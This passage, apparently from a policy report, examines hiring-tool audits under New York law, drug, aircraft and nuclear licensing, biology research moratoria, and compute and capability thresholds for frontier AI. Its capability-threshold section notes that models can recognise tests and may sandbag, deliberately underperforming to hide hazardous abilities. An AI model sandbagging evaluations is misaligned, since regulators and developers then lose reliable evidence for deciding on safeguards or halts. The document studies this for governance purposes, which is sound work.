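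The study does not establish that about 95% of employers were breaking the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's judgment. Each employer decides for itself whether it meets this test, so two companies can use the same product and reach different answers. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. An outsider cannot tell an employer that has no tool from one that is hiding its audit, a situation the researchers call null compliance.

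Most of the employers studied hire Cornell graduates, so the results may not hold for other kinds of work. The students also did not submit applications, so they would have missed any notice sent only to applicants. But if trained students with half an hour to search could not find the documents, ordinary applicants probably won't either, and the law depends on applicants reading them.

Almost all the published results looked good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that, in their experience, many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below 0.8, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then decided not to post it. Employers have a financial reason to withhold bad results. By the researchers' calculation, the fine for breaking the city's law is at most $547,500 a year, while a discrimination case could cost far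 more. The researchers could not prove that employers had withheld bad results, but their data are what one would expect if many had.

A larger study found more unfavorable results in published audits. For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent more than a year collecting every audit they could find. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, and 53% of the audits had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. This is consistent with the earlier count because a single audit contains many ratios, and one low ratio is enough to include it in the 53%. The finding does show that employers published some unfavorable results.

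The quality of the audits was a bigger problem. The law allows auditors to use test data when a tool has too little data from past use, and 16% of the reports used it. In some of these, the auditor had generated applicants' scores at random, so those audits did not measure how the tool treats real people. Auditors may also pool data from several employers, so a company can post an audit with little or no information about its own hiring.

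In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was missing. Suppose that another 50 people applied in the example above without giving their sex. If all of them were women whom the tool rejected, it advanced only 40 of 150 women, and the impact ratio falls from 0.8 to 0.53. If all were women whom it advanced, the ratio rises to 1.2. Gerchick and colleagues did this kind of calculation on the published results and found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8 in the worst case. The share was 28% when they assumed, more realistically, that applicants with missing data had the same mix of race and sex as the others. Even then, the published ratio is often too uncertain to show whether a tool passes the four-fifths rule.

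Enforcement was weak too. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarizes a December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller of the city department responsible for the law, covering the law's first two years. The department relied on complaints, but 75% of the state auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. City staff had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while state auditors found at least 17 possible violations among the same 32. City staff had not followed their own written procedure or consulted the city's technology office.

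The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations, and the law firm WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes the department as generally more aggressive under its new commissioner. Self-reporting is also a weakness in the city's own use of AI. The city relies on its agencies to report which AI tools they use, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026).

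All this evidence concerns whether employers published audits and whether the audits were any good, not whether the law reduced discrimination. To find that out, researchers would need hiring outcomes from before and after July 2023, including from employers that posted nothing, and a way to separate the law's effect from other changes in hiring. *Null Compliance* concludes that the law's design makes this impossible, because nobody outside the companies knows which of them use the tools. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) ordered a study of how such tools affect employees, which is closer to the right question but does not cover the effect of the audits.

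### What turns an assessment into a gate

An assessment can block a project only if someone has decided in advance which results are unacceptable. The Endangered Species Act sets such a standard for wildlife, and the rules that Anderljung and colleagues proposed for frontier models would set one by tying the terms of release to the findings. New York could have set one by banning tools with an impact ratio below some limit.

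Voluntary guidance for AI developers already recommends stopping rules. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) advises developers to set limits on the risk they will tolerate and to check those limits before each major stage of development or deployment. It quotes the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which advises that when catastrophic risks are present, "development and deployment should cease in a safe manner" until the risks can be managed. However, the developer decides whether a risk is catastrophic and whether it has become manageable.

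An outside reviewer could make that judgment instead, but New York's experience shows that formal independence is not enough. Employers choose and pay their auditors, and *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules leave auditors to decide how to get access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Most employers lease their tools from a vendor, so neither they nor their auditors usually have access to the inner workings or the training data. Gerchick and colleagues describe an auditor that passed tools even where it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants, and they found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool. Public officials are not necessarily better, as the 32 reviews by the city's own staff showed. A reviewer needs full access, enough expertise to challenge the company, and an income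 that does not depend on the result.

Someone must also have the power to refuse approval. Canada's original rule for Level IV systems gave ministers this power, but only over the government's own departments. Regulators who receive an assessment under Article 27 of the EU AI Act do not have it, whereas a licensing agency would.

Requiring companies to pass an assessment before they can proceed also gives them more reason to avoid it. Many New York employers may have treated themselves as exempt from the law when the only consequence of complying was having to publish embarrassing results. If a low impact ratio meant they had to stop using the tool, more of them would presumably claim that the law did not cover them. Such a requirement therefore needs a test of coverage that the company cannot control, such as the amount of computation used in training. Regulators would also have to search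 for companies that fail to come forward, since they cannot rely on complaints from people who do not know that an assessment was due.

### Why these methods fit frontier models poorly

A hiring tool repeatedly does one kind of job, sorting applicants, and an auditor with good data can count whom it selected. Mistakes are frequent enough to measure, and the four-fifths rule offers a reference point that people already accept. Benefits software is similar. Frontier models, by contrast, have thousands of uses, many of which the developer does not foresee. The worst harms under discussion, such as biological attacks aided by a model, have not happened, so auditors have no past cases from which to calculate a rate.

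Canada's scoring method was made for ordinary software, not frontier models, and it handles rare but extreme dangers poorly. If it were applied to a frontier model, the worst possible answers to all 20 impact questions would add 52 points, or 31% of the maximum. The model would be rated Level II, moderate impact, unless it scored about 34 more points elsewhere, for example because it used sensitive personal data. Because the points are added together, harmless answers in one area can offset a catastrophic answer in another. Unknown risks get the lowest score, which would make the problem worse because developers often do not know what a new model can do.

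Local Law 144 and Article 27 also apply to organizations that use AI, so an assessment of how a bank uses a model would miss the risks of theft and internal deployment at the company that built it. The EU's systemic-risk assessment avoids this problem because it applies to developers and covers the model's capabilities, but it depends on tests that a model may recognize as tests. Barrett and colleagues advise developers to track important risks even when they cannot yet measure them. That is sensible for a list of concerns, but a rule that stops development above a certain level of risk needs a way to estimate that level.

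American environmental regulators faced a similar difficulty. They once required agencies to analyze the worst case when important information about a project's effects was missing. After heavy criticism, the regulators replaced this rule with one requiring a summary of the credible scientific evidence and an evaluation based on generally accepted methods. The Supreme Court approved of the change in the Methow Valley case, partly because worst-case analysis had put too much emphasis on highly speculative harms. The newer rule is reasonable for a dam or a ski resort, since engineers and biologists have studied many earlier ones. But researchers disagree about which catastrophes from a frontier model are speculative, and they have no generally accepted method for estimating the probability of such catastrophes. A law requiring an assessment of such a model would have to specify how to treat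 unprecedented harms, or the developer writing the assessment would decide.

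## What licensing and research moratoria did in other fields

For decades, regulators of medicines, airliners and nuclear reactors have had the power to refuse approval, so their records show some of the benefits and drawbacks of that power. The best-known halts were in biology, where scientists or governments have several times stopped a line of research because it looked too dangerous.

### Drug approval after thalidomide

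Around 1960, the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 babies, mostly outside the United States. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had withheld approval under a 1938 law, although some American doctors had received the drug for experiments. The scandal still helped a much stricter law pass Congress in 1962. Before then, as Peltzman (1973) explains in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, the FDA had at most 180 days to block a new drug, and could do so only on safety grounds. The new law required companies to also prove that their drugs worked, removed the deadline, and allowed the FDA to change or stop clinical trials.

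Companies introduced an average of 41.5 drugs with new active ingredients each year from 1951 to 1962, and 16.1 from 1963 to 1970. Peltzman used data from before the law to model how the number of new drugs depended on the size of the market and the number of drugs already developed. The model predicted about 41 new drugs a year for the years after the law, so he attributed the whole drop to the law. He estimated that patients lost as much as they would have from a 5–10% tax on drug purchases, even after counting the money they no longer wasted on useless drugs. This estimate leaves out the law's effect on safety, which matters most for a comparison with AI.

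Critics replied that the decline began some months before the law took effect and that other countries saw a decline too. Drug companies may also have become more careful on their own after thalidomide. *The Safety and Efficacy of New Drug Approval* (Gieringer, 1985) accepts these points but notes that most economists still found some harm to innovation. Peltzman's comparison with Britain supports this finding. The United States introduced 13% more new drugs than Britain in 1960–61 but only about half as many in 1966–71, so a worldwide slowdown cannot explain the whole American decline. The law probably caused a large part of it, but not all.

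Gieringer tried to measure the effects of drug approval rules in lives instead of money. He took the fall in death rates from conditions such as stroke and high blood pressure between 1950 and 1977, asked medical experts how much of it was due to new drugs, and assumed that a year's delay in approval would postpone all of that benefit by a year. By this estimate, delays of 8 to 19 months would cause 21,000 to 120,000 deaths per decade. He also compared drug disasters in the United States with those in countries that had looser rules, and estimated that strict approval rules prevented 5,000 to 10,000 deaths and serious injuries per decade.

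Delays in approving drugs can kill people. In November 1981, the FDA approved the heart drug timolol for preventing second heart attacks, seven months after a study showed that it could save 6,500 to 10,000 American lives a year. Gieringer estimated that the delay led to roughly 4,000 to 5,800 deaths, although doctors could already have prescribed a similar drug.

The totals are much less certain than this example. Most of the lives in Gieringer's calculation come from drugs that the FDA approved before 1962, when delays were short. The countries with looser rules still had some regulation, and nobody can count the dangerous drugs that companies dropped because they expected the FDA to reject them. Gieringer's paper also appeared in the journal of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that has continued to make the argument. A Cato Institute article (2024) calls the 1962 law a bigger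 tragedy than thalidomide.

Better evidence comes from the 1990s, when Congress let the FDA charge companies fees to pay for faster reviews. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2005), in *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*, estimated that the change saved the equivalent of 180,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that drugs that later proved unsafe cost no more than about 56,000 years. But the fees came with deadlines, and Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) found that the FDA made a disproportionate number of its decisions just before them. Drugs approved in those last weeks had more safety problems later. An earlier version of this research, summarized in KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*, found severe problems in 14% of 97 drugs approved close to a deadline and in 3% of the other 216. Carpenter cautioned that nobody can say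 whether two more months would have made the difference for any single drug.

These findings are consistent with each other if extra reviewers help and hard deadlines hurt. That would be useful for an AI agency to know, because it would face pressure to decide within weeks.

Thalidomide is a weaker argument for advance testing than it seems. When researchers later gave the drug to animals, 13 of 22 experiments failed to reveal its effects, so more laboratory tests might well have cleared it. The United States escaped largely because the FDA was slow and the evidence arrived from West Germany first. A country that licenses AI could also learn from an accident in another country, but not if the accident crosses borders. Even a very bad drug harms a limited number of people before doctors notice, so delaying drugs can easily do more harm than it prevents. Delaying AI would also do some harm,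 but the worst harm from AI has no such limit.

### Why the drug model fits AI badly

In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) examine the conditions under which approval regulation can work. They define it as required testing combined with a veto, where the regulator uses the test results to decide whether a company may go on to the next stage. Each part strengthens the other. A company tests more than it otherwise would because the regulator wants more proof than the company needs for its own decision. A drug company also earns most from its newest products, so it has a strong reason to keep the regulator's trust while the next ones await approval.

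Drug licensing assumes a product that stays the same. Thousands of patients take the same molecule, so a regulator can combine the evidence from all of them. AI models keep changing after release, so a regulator would struggle to define the product it is approving, or to tell whether an accident with one version points to a risk in another.

Drug reviewers also know roughly what can go wrong. They look for liver damage, for instance, because scientists have studied it for decades, and trials are large enough to estimate how often it occurs. Nobody has comparable knowledge about frontier models. Carpenter and Ezell compare red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behavior, to the stress tests that regulators ran before the 2008 financial crisis. Those tests did not include a large enough fall in house prices because their designers had not foreseen one.

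Another difference is that a failed drug harms no one if it is never sold, whereas an unreleased AI model is still worth stealing. Carpenter and Ezell, like Anderljung and colleagues, therefore consider requiring approval before large training runs.

The regulator also has to know that the tests took place. Drug trials involve hospitals, outside scientists and registration with the FDA, so they are hard to hide. AI developers do much of their testing in private and document it unevenly. Even the FDA loses much of its leverage over a company once it approves a drug. Companies had promised 85 follow-up studies of drugs approved in 2008, but five years later they had completed only 26. An AI license that relied on monitoring after release would probably have the same problem unless the agency could easily suspend the license.

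Carpenter and Ezell do not rule out approval. They share Salvador's hope that frontier training needs too many chips to hide. They would build on what already exists: registration, reports of test results, a system for reporting accidents, and better tests. A veto could follow once regulators had learned enough to use it well. American drug law developed in roughly this order. From 1906 the government could only remove bad drugs from sale, and in the 1930s it began to review the safety of drugs before they went on sale.

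They also answer the fear that countries will compete by loosening their rules. European drug regulation was once less strict than American regulation, but it moved toward the American model.

Learning step by step is risky because the worst accidents may leave no chance to correct the mistake. Drug law got stricter mostly after crises. If AI regulators wait for a comparable crisis, the delay could do great harm, so the case for an early veto is stronger for catastrophic risks than for ordinary ones.

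### The Boeing 737 MAX

In aircraft certification, as in AI licensing, the company that makes the product understands it far better than the regulator does. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has let manufacturers' employees do some of its checks for more than 50 years, and it expanded the practice in 2005. Boeing staff could then certify parts of an aircraft on the agency's behalf, which was supposed to free the FAA's own engineers to work on new or critical designs.

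The FAA approved the 737 MAX in March 2017. One crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. Both planes had new software that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. The software relied on a single sensor to measure the angle between the wings and the oncoming air. When that sensor failed, the software repeatedly forced the nose down, more than 20 times on the Indonesian flight.

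*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, blames both Boeing and the FAA. Boeing employees acting for the FAA knew of some safety problems and raised them inside the company, but did not tell the agency because no rule required it. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of these employees said they had felt "undue pressure". Senior FAA managers sometimes overruled their own engineers in Boeing's favor. Both Boeing and the FAA maintained that the certification had followed the rules. If they were right, a licensing system can approve an aircraft that meets every requirement but is still deadly.

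The review also concentrated on what had changed since earlier models. The MAX was the twelfth variant of an aircraft that the FAA first certified in 1967, so it did not have to meet many later safety rules. The committee's staff think a review of the whole aircraft might have revealed the danger. An expert panel appointed by the Transportation Department disagreed, since the specialists it interviewed all said a fresh certification would not have produced a safer airplane. But a separate group of aviation authorities warned that small changes can affect a whole aircraft and its crew, and even the department's panel wanted more attention to the combined effect of changes. Regulators who looked only at each update to an AI model could miss such combined effects.

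The FAA grounded the MAX three days after the second crash, later than China and many other countries, and kept it grounded for 20 months. It also took back Boeing's power to issue the safety certificate for each newly built plane. In July 2026 it restored this power for the 737 MAX and 787 after an eight-month safety review, according to Walsh (2026) in *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications*. Scripps News' *FAA will allow Boeing to resume certifying planes* (2026) confirms that the change covers all Boeing planes of these two types. The FAA certified a larger version of the MAX in October 2026, after years of delay. That approval brought new safety requirements for the whole MAX fleet, as Ryan (2026) reports in *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*.

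The FAA tightened its control after the crashes and then handed part of the work back. It evidently finds it hard to manage without the manufacturer's staff, and an AI agency would start with far fewer specialists. Aviation licensing has a good record overall, and flying had become much safer in the two decades before the crashes. But investigators can usually establish why an airplane crashed, and the FAA can ground every aircraft of the same type within hours, whereas nobody can withdraw every copy of an AI model that people have already downloaded.

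### Nuclear reactors

Many people think American regulators were too strict with nuclear power, even if they were too lenient with Boeing. Since 1954, a company has needed a federal license to build or run a reactor. For decades this meant getting a construction permit first and an operating license years later, when the plant was nearly finished. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress moved regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which opened in 1975. The new commission later adopted explicit targets for acceptable risk, as aviation regulators have done.

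Utilities later canceled every reactor they ordered between 1975 and 1978, then ordered none for almost 30 years. Critics of the regulators blame rules that kept changing during construction, forcing builders to tear out finished work. The requirements grew again after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979. In *The Nuclear Energy Option* (1990), the physicist Bernard Cohen estimated that this tightening quadrupled the cost of a plant, after adjusting for inflation.

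The timing does not fit this explanation very well. Reactor orders had dried up before Three Mile Island, because electricity demand grew much more slowly after the 1973 oil shock and interest rates were rising. Utilities also canceled coal plants in those years. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020), a study of five decades of construction costs, traced more than half of the increase between 1976 and 1987 to indirect expenses, such as supervising workers. It found that safety rules explained only part of the rising cost of containment buildings. Regulation may still have contributed to the indirect expenses, since extra inspections and rebuilding also create supervision costs.

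A 1989 reform let companies get one combined license before building. The first two reactors completed under it, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, still opened about seven years late and cost more than twice the original estimate. South Korea also licenses reactors, but it lowered its costs by building the same designs repeatedly. Licensing probably made American reactors more expensive, but it does not seem to have ended construction on its own.

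Whatever the cause, utilities burned more coal than they would have with more reactors, and the pollution killed people. An AI regulator could likewise cause harm by blocking something safer than the alternative. The clearest practical warning is about rules that change mid-project. In Salvador's licensing design, the agency and the developer would still be writing the requirements while the model trained, so the finished model could fail a requirement nobody had mentioned when training began.

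### The recombinant DNA moratorium, 1974–75

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues objected because the virus could cause tumors in rodents, and Berg postponed the experiment. As the methods became easier, more scientists worried that someone would create a new disease by accident.

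In July 1974, Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to put off two kinds of experiments. One would have given bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would have joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself in a cell. Other research in molecular biology continued. The letter asked that the delay last until scientists understood the hazards better or had ways to stop the new molecules from spreading, and it called for an international meeting.

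Nobody could enforce the request, and any laboratory with the right materials could have ignored it, but no violation has come to light. Few laboratories had the skills, most of them depended on public grants, and their scientists knew each other. Hardly any companies worked in the field yet. A researcher who broke the moratorium would also have had to publish the result to get credit for it.

The meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference center in California. About 140 participants agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions that matched the estimated danger. Riskier experiments would need more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the lab, and a few experiments would remain off limits. In 1976, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these ideas into rules for the research it funded. It began to relax the rules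 within about three years, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed little or no special approval.

As far as anyone knows, the research never made the public ill. The precautions may be the reason, but the NIH later dropped most of them and no disaster followed, which suggests that the original fears were exaggerated. James Watson, who had signed the letter, soon regretted it.

Compliance weakened once researchers could expect commercial rewards. In 1977 a University of California, San Francisco team racing to copy the insulin gene used a piece of carrier DNA before the NIH had certified it. The team later said it had destroyed the material and started again. Frontier AI developers are in a position much more like that team's than that of the academics who stopped their experiments in 1974. Biologists could also study their hazard on a small scale, using weakened bacteria in sealed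 laboratories. It is less clear that experiments on small AI models would reveal the dangers of large ones.

### Pauses on gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function research gives an organism new abilities. The controversial kind makes a dangerous virus spread more easily or cause worse disease, usually to learn how a pandemic might start. In 2011, two teams announced that they had made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. In January 2012, flu researchers agreed to stop such work for 60 days, but the pause lasted about a year.

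The US government imposed its own pause in October 2014, after a summer in which staff at a federal laboratory may have been exposed to live anthrax and workers found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom on the NIH campus. The government stopped new funding for experiments that could be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more contagious among mammals through the air, and asked researchers who already had funding to stop voluntarily. Laboratories abroad or with private funding could continue, and the NIH soon made exceptions for several of its own projects, including some that adapted MERS to mice to test treatments.

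The definition of gain-of-function research also caused trouble. In 2016 the NIH let a group it funded keep working with a laboratory in Wuhan, China, to combine parts of bat coronaviruses, because officials did not expect the resulting viruses to be more dangerous to people. Scientists and politicians still argue over whether that work should have counted as gain-of-function research. A halt on "dangerous" AI training would likewise depend on predicting, before training, whether a system would be dangerous.

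The pause was to last until the government had studied the risks and benefits and written a new policy, which took three years. In December 2017, the government lifted the pause and introduced a review for experiments likely to create a potential pandemic virus. Only a handful of projects went through this review, partly because the agency that wanted to fund a project also decided whether to refer it.

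Questions about the origin of Covid-19 revived the issue. In May 2025, President Trump ordered an end to federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in China and other countries of concern, and suspended other federally funded research of this kind until a new policy was ready. Officials had 120 days to write the policy and missed the deadline. Trump also asked for a plan to cover research without federal money, which the earlier pause had not covered. Cutting off funds works reasonably well on American virologists because most of them depend on grants. AI companies get their money from investors and customers, so a government would need another way to stop them, such as control over chips.

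### Mirror life

Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right hand, and all known life uses the same form of each. Mirror bacteria would be built entirely from the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists wrote in *Science* that nobody should create them, and published a long technical report explaining why. Immune systems and the viruses that infect bacteria both recognize microbes partly by the shape of their molecules, so mirror bacteria might escape both, spread through the environment, and cause fatal infections in people, animals and plants.

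Nobody knows how to make a mirror organism, and the scientists thought it would take at least another decade. Several of them had worked toward it themselves before changing their minds. They wanted most work on individual mirror molecules to continue, because these could make longer-lasting drugs. But they asked funders not to support research aimed at creating mirror organisms unless there is compelling evidence that mirror life would not be extraordinarily dangerous. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to build it, just as Ralston would for AI that rapidly improves itself.

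No one is known to have defied the call, but no one could have made mirror bacteria yet. Compliance will be properly tested when more laboratories have the necessary skills. Stopping now requires little sacrifice because no company sells mirror bacteria and few careers depend on them. By contrast, companies have sold frontier AI for years, and many careers depend on it. A similar agreement on AI would have a better chance if it covered a particular kind that nobody has built or begun to profit from.

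### What the successful halts had in common

The moratorium of 1974 held as far as anyone can tell, and the funding pause of 2014 mostly held within its narrow limits. Both stopped particular experiments and let nearby research continue, which meant that few scientists had to give up all their work. The people who could have broken them were few and easy to identify, and either valued their colleagues' good opinion or needed government money. Breaking the rules would not have made anyone rich. Each halt also came with a plan to end it through a meeting or study that would lead to new rules. That gave researchers a reason to wait, though the second process took three years, which would be a very long time in AI.

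Some of these conditions exist in AI. Only a few companies develop frontier models, and they need large numbers of chips. But the rewards for continuing are enormous, rival companies and countries cannot easily check on each other, and there is no agreement on what evidence would justify starting again. A halt on all frontier training would also be much broader than either of the biological halts.

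A shared professional norm can fail even when there are no large profits to be made by breaking it. In 2015, scientists at an international summit declared it irresponsible to make genetically edited babies before the safety questions were settled. He Jiankui, a researcher in China, was able to break that norm in secret with modest resources. He announced the birth of two edited babies in 2018 and later went to prison.

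These cases are too few to establish what makes a halt succeed, and the features that the successful ones share could be coincidences. They are also the famous cases, and moratoria that scientists quietly ignored have left fewer records. Licensing has a similar problem, because investigators wrote hundreds of pages about the 737 MAX but the crashes that inspectors prevent go unreported. The biological halts may have held mainly because few people badly wanted to break them, in which case they are poor evidence about how AI companies would behave.

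## Where to set the stopping point: compute, capability and risk thresholds

A rule that stops AI development has to specify when it applies, as biologists did when they named the experiments covered by their 1974 pause. Most proposals define that point by computation, capability or risk. A compute threshold is an amount of computation used in training, a capability threshold is something the model can do, and a risk threshold is a probability of a given amount of harm. Computation is easy to measure but only loosely related to danger. The public cares about risk, but nobody can yet estimate it reliably for AI. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) therefore proposes using compute thresholds to identify models that need a closer look and capability thresholds to trigger safeguards or a pause. Risk thresholds would mainly help regulators and companies decide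 where to set the capability thresholds.

### Measuring computation

A developer can estimate the computation in a training run before it begins. For most large language models, a good approximation is

C = 6ND

where C is the computation in FLOP, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token: two to make a prediction and four to work out how to correct it.

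The largest Llama 3.1 model, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. At about six FLOP per parameter per token, training it took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. EU law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, and this model used almost four times that amount. US state laws on frontier models, such as California's SB 53, start at 10^26 FLOP, and the model used only 38% of that. Under both the EU and state laws, crossing the threshold brings extra duties but does not stop the project.

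The developer can also calculate training compute from its hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the running time, each chip's top speed and the share of that speed achieved in practice. The training run above would take about 55 days on 16,000 chips that each have a top speed of 989 trillion operations a second and run at half that speed. The two methods rely on different records, so an inspector could use one to check the other.

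The European Commission accepts any estimate that the developer believes is accurate to within 30%. A company that reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the European threshold, may therefore have used 1.2 × 10^25. The company has to count the computation used to generate private training data, including data it throws away. It can leave out safety tests, failed experiments and the training of any larger model whose outputs it uses to teach a smaller one, a technique called distillation. This last exclusion leaves a substantial gap, because a company could train a very large model, keep it for internal use and sell a small model that has learned many of the same abilities but falls well below the threshold.

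The amount of computation used to train a model is also a poor guide to what the model is for. The Commission normally treats a model that can generate language as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP. But a chess program trained with ten times that much computation would not count as general-purpose, because it can only play chess.

### Why a fixed number goes out of date

Researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) collects estimates ranging from a threefold to a sixtyfold reduction each year. The halving every eight months that Salvador assumed is near the bottom of this range. Suppose a dangerous ability takes 10^26 FLOP today. In two years it would take about 10^25 at the slow rate, which is roughly the European threshold. At the fast rate it would take less than 3 × 10^22, too little for the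 Commission to presume the model was general-purpose. A regulator who does not know which rate is right cannot choose a compute threshold that will still work in two years.

Computation after pre-training weakens the threshold in another way. Fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model with further training, typically takes less than 1% of the computation used in pre-training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). European law counts this computation, but fine-tuning can change what a model does while barely raising the total. Computation during use does not count, though a model often gives better answers if it reasons for longer, or if it tries a problem many times and picks the best result. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests, using illustrative figures, that an ability requiring 10^26 FLOP of training might need only 10^24 if the model used more computation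 on each question. The paper compares the EU's AI Act, the revoked American executive order and Britain's emerging rules, and finds that none attaches a duty to computation during use.

Supporters of compute thresholds disagree about whether the threshold should rise or fall. Belfield wants it to rise over time so that it affects only a few frontier systems, while Barnett wants governments to lower it whenever dangerous models become possible with less computation. Salvador left this conflict between sparing small firms and covering capable models unresolved. Barnett's approach makes more sense for a rule that stops development, because a dangerous model does not become safer when more companies can build it.

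EU law combines the two ideas awkwardly, because it defines the models it is concerned with by comparison to the most advanced ones, which improve constantly, but has kept the same numerical threshold. The Commission can change that number without a new law. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April 2026 that tens of models would probably pass the threshold within months. Experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one.

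*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes keeping a threshold current through an expert panel, which would regularly compare models on a broad set of tests and lower the threshold when a new model matched older ones with less computation. If the new model needed half as much, the panel might halve the threshold. However, the panel would learn that the threshold was too high only after someone had trained such a model. The threshold may also slightly slow the efficiency gains that make it outdated, since researchers need computation to test new methods, as *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) points out.

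### Writing and testing a capability threshold

A capability threshold specifies a model ability that should trigger safeguards or a halt. A typical threshold might cover any model that gives people without expert training meaningful help in making a biological weapon. To apply it, a tester has to know who these people are, which tasks they will attempt, what they could have done without the model and how much improvement is too much.

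Developers usually begin with sets of questions, which take little effort to run but test only the model's knowledge. Experts may then try to get dangerous help from it. The most direct test is an uplift study, in which some volunteers attempt a harmless version of a dangerous task with the model and others attempt it without the model.

Suppose each group has 50 volunteers, and six succeed with the model and two without it. That is a success rate of 12% compared with 4%, but with groups this small, the result is consistent with anything from a slight hindrance to a gain of about 18 percentage points. A larger study would narrow the range, but the tester would still need a rule for whether a gain of eight points is too large.

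Most published thresholds contain no such rule. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), written after a workshop with 22 experts, argues that phrases such as "meaningful uplift" identify the right concern but lack the numbers needed for consistent enforcement. Two regulators could read the study above and reach opposite but equally defensible decisions. Companies' own policies have often been just as vague, as *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) also found.

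Capability tests can be wrong, and they are more likely to miss an ability than to indicate one that the model lacks. A model that completes a task under fair conditions has the ability, but when a model fails, the testers may have prompted it badly or left out a tool that a determined user would add. Ansari notes that a fairly modest model can become a powerful agent once someone gives it tools and a lasting memory, so a test of the model alone can underestimate what people will be able to do with it.

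A model can also affect its own test results. Workshop participants cited models' ability to recognize tests as one reason that scores are a poor basis for estimating risk. Barrett and colleagues list the related danger of sandbagging, where a model performs below its real ability on a test for hazardous skills. A low score may therefore reflect either weak ability or sandbagging. Older tests are also becoming too easy to show differences between the strongest models. Al Ramiah and colleagues prefer compute thresholds mainly because a test for known dangers cannot reveal a kind of failure that nobody has thought of.

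A partial remedy is to act before the model reaches the dangerous level. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends that developers report abilities well below those that would trigger a pause. They would test models at regular intervals, and also whenever effective compute (training computation adjusted for better methods) grows by a set factor. Company policies in 2025 set this factor between two and six. With a factor of six, a model could improve a great deal between tests, so the gap between the reporting level and the stopping level would have to be wide. A wide gap guards against modest errors but gives little protection against a model that deliberately hides its abilities.

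### Probability and harm

Risk combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be, most simply by multiplying the two. A 1 in 1,000 chance of a million deaths gives an expected loss of 1,000 deaths, the same as an accident certain to kill 1,000 people. Many regulators treat these two cases differently, setting a separate maximum probability for each size of accident.

US aviation guidance says a failure that would prevent an airplane from continuing to fly and landing safely should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight hour. Engineers can check a design against this limit by combining the failure rates of its parts. If a crash requires three independent systems to fail in the same hour, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in that hour, the combined chance is one in a billion. The calculation is wrong if the systems share a weakness, or if one part can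 cause the accident alone, as the single sensor on the 737 MAX did.

British nuclear regulators use two limits. They consider a reactor unacceptable if it exposes a member of the public to more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year, and broadly acceptable if that chance is below 1 in a million. Between these limits, the operator has to keep reducing the risk until further safety measures would cost grossly more than they are worth.

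Koessler and colleagues want AI developers and regulators to set risk thresholds, but not to let those thresholds decide cases automatically. They would first choose an acceptable level of risk, then trace how a model could cause harm and find the level of capability at which the risk becomes too high. That level becomes the capability threshold, which testers can check more reliably than they can estimate the risk itself.

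Suppose a government allows each model to add at most 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a biological attack that kills more than 1,000 people. Analysts believe that ten groups attempt such an attack each year, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of success. The existing risk is then about 1 in 10,000 a year, and a model that doubled every group's chances would use up the whole allowance. But if there were really 100 groups, a 10% increase in their chances would use it up, and an uplift study with 50 people in each arm could not detect an increase that small. Underestimating the number of groups by a factor of ten would therefore set the capability threshold ten times too high.

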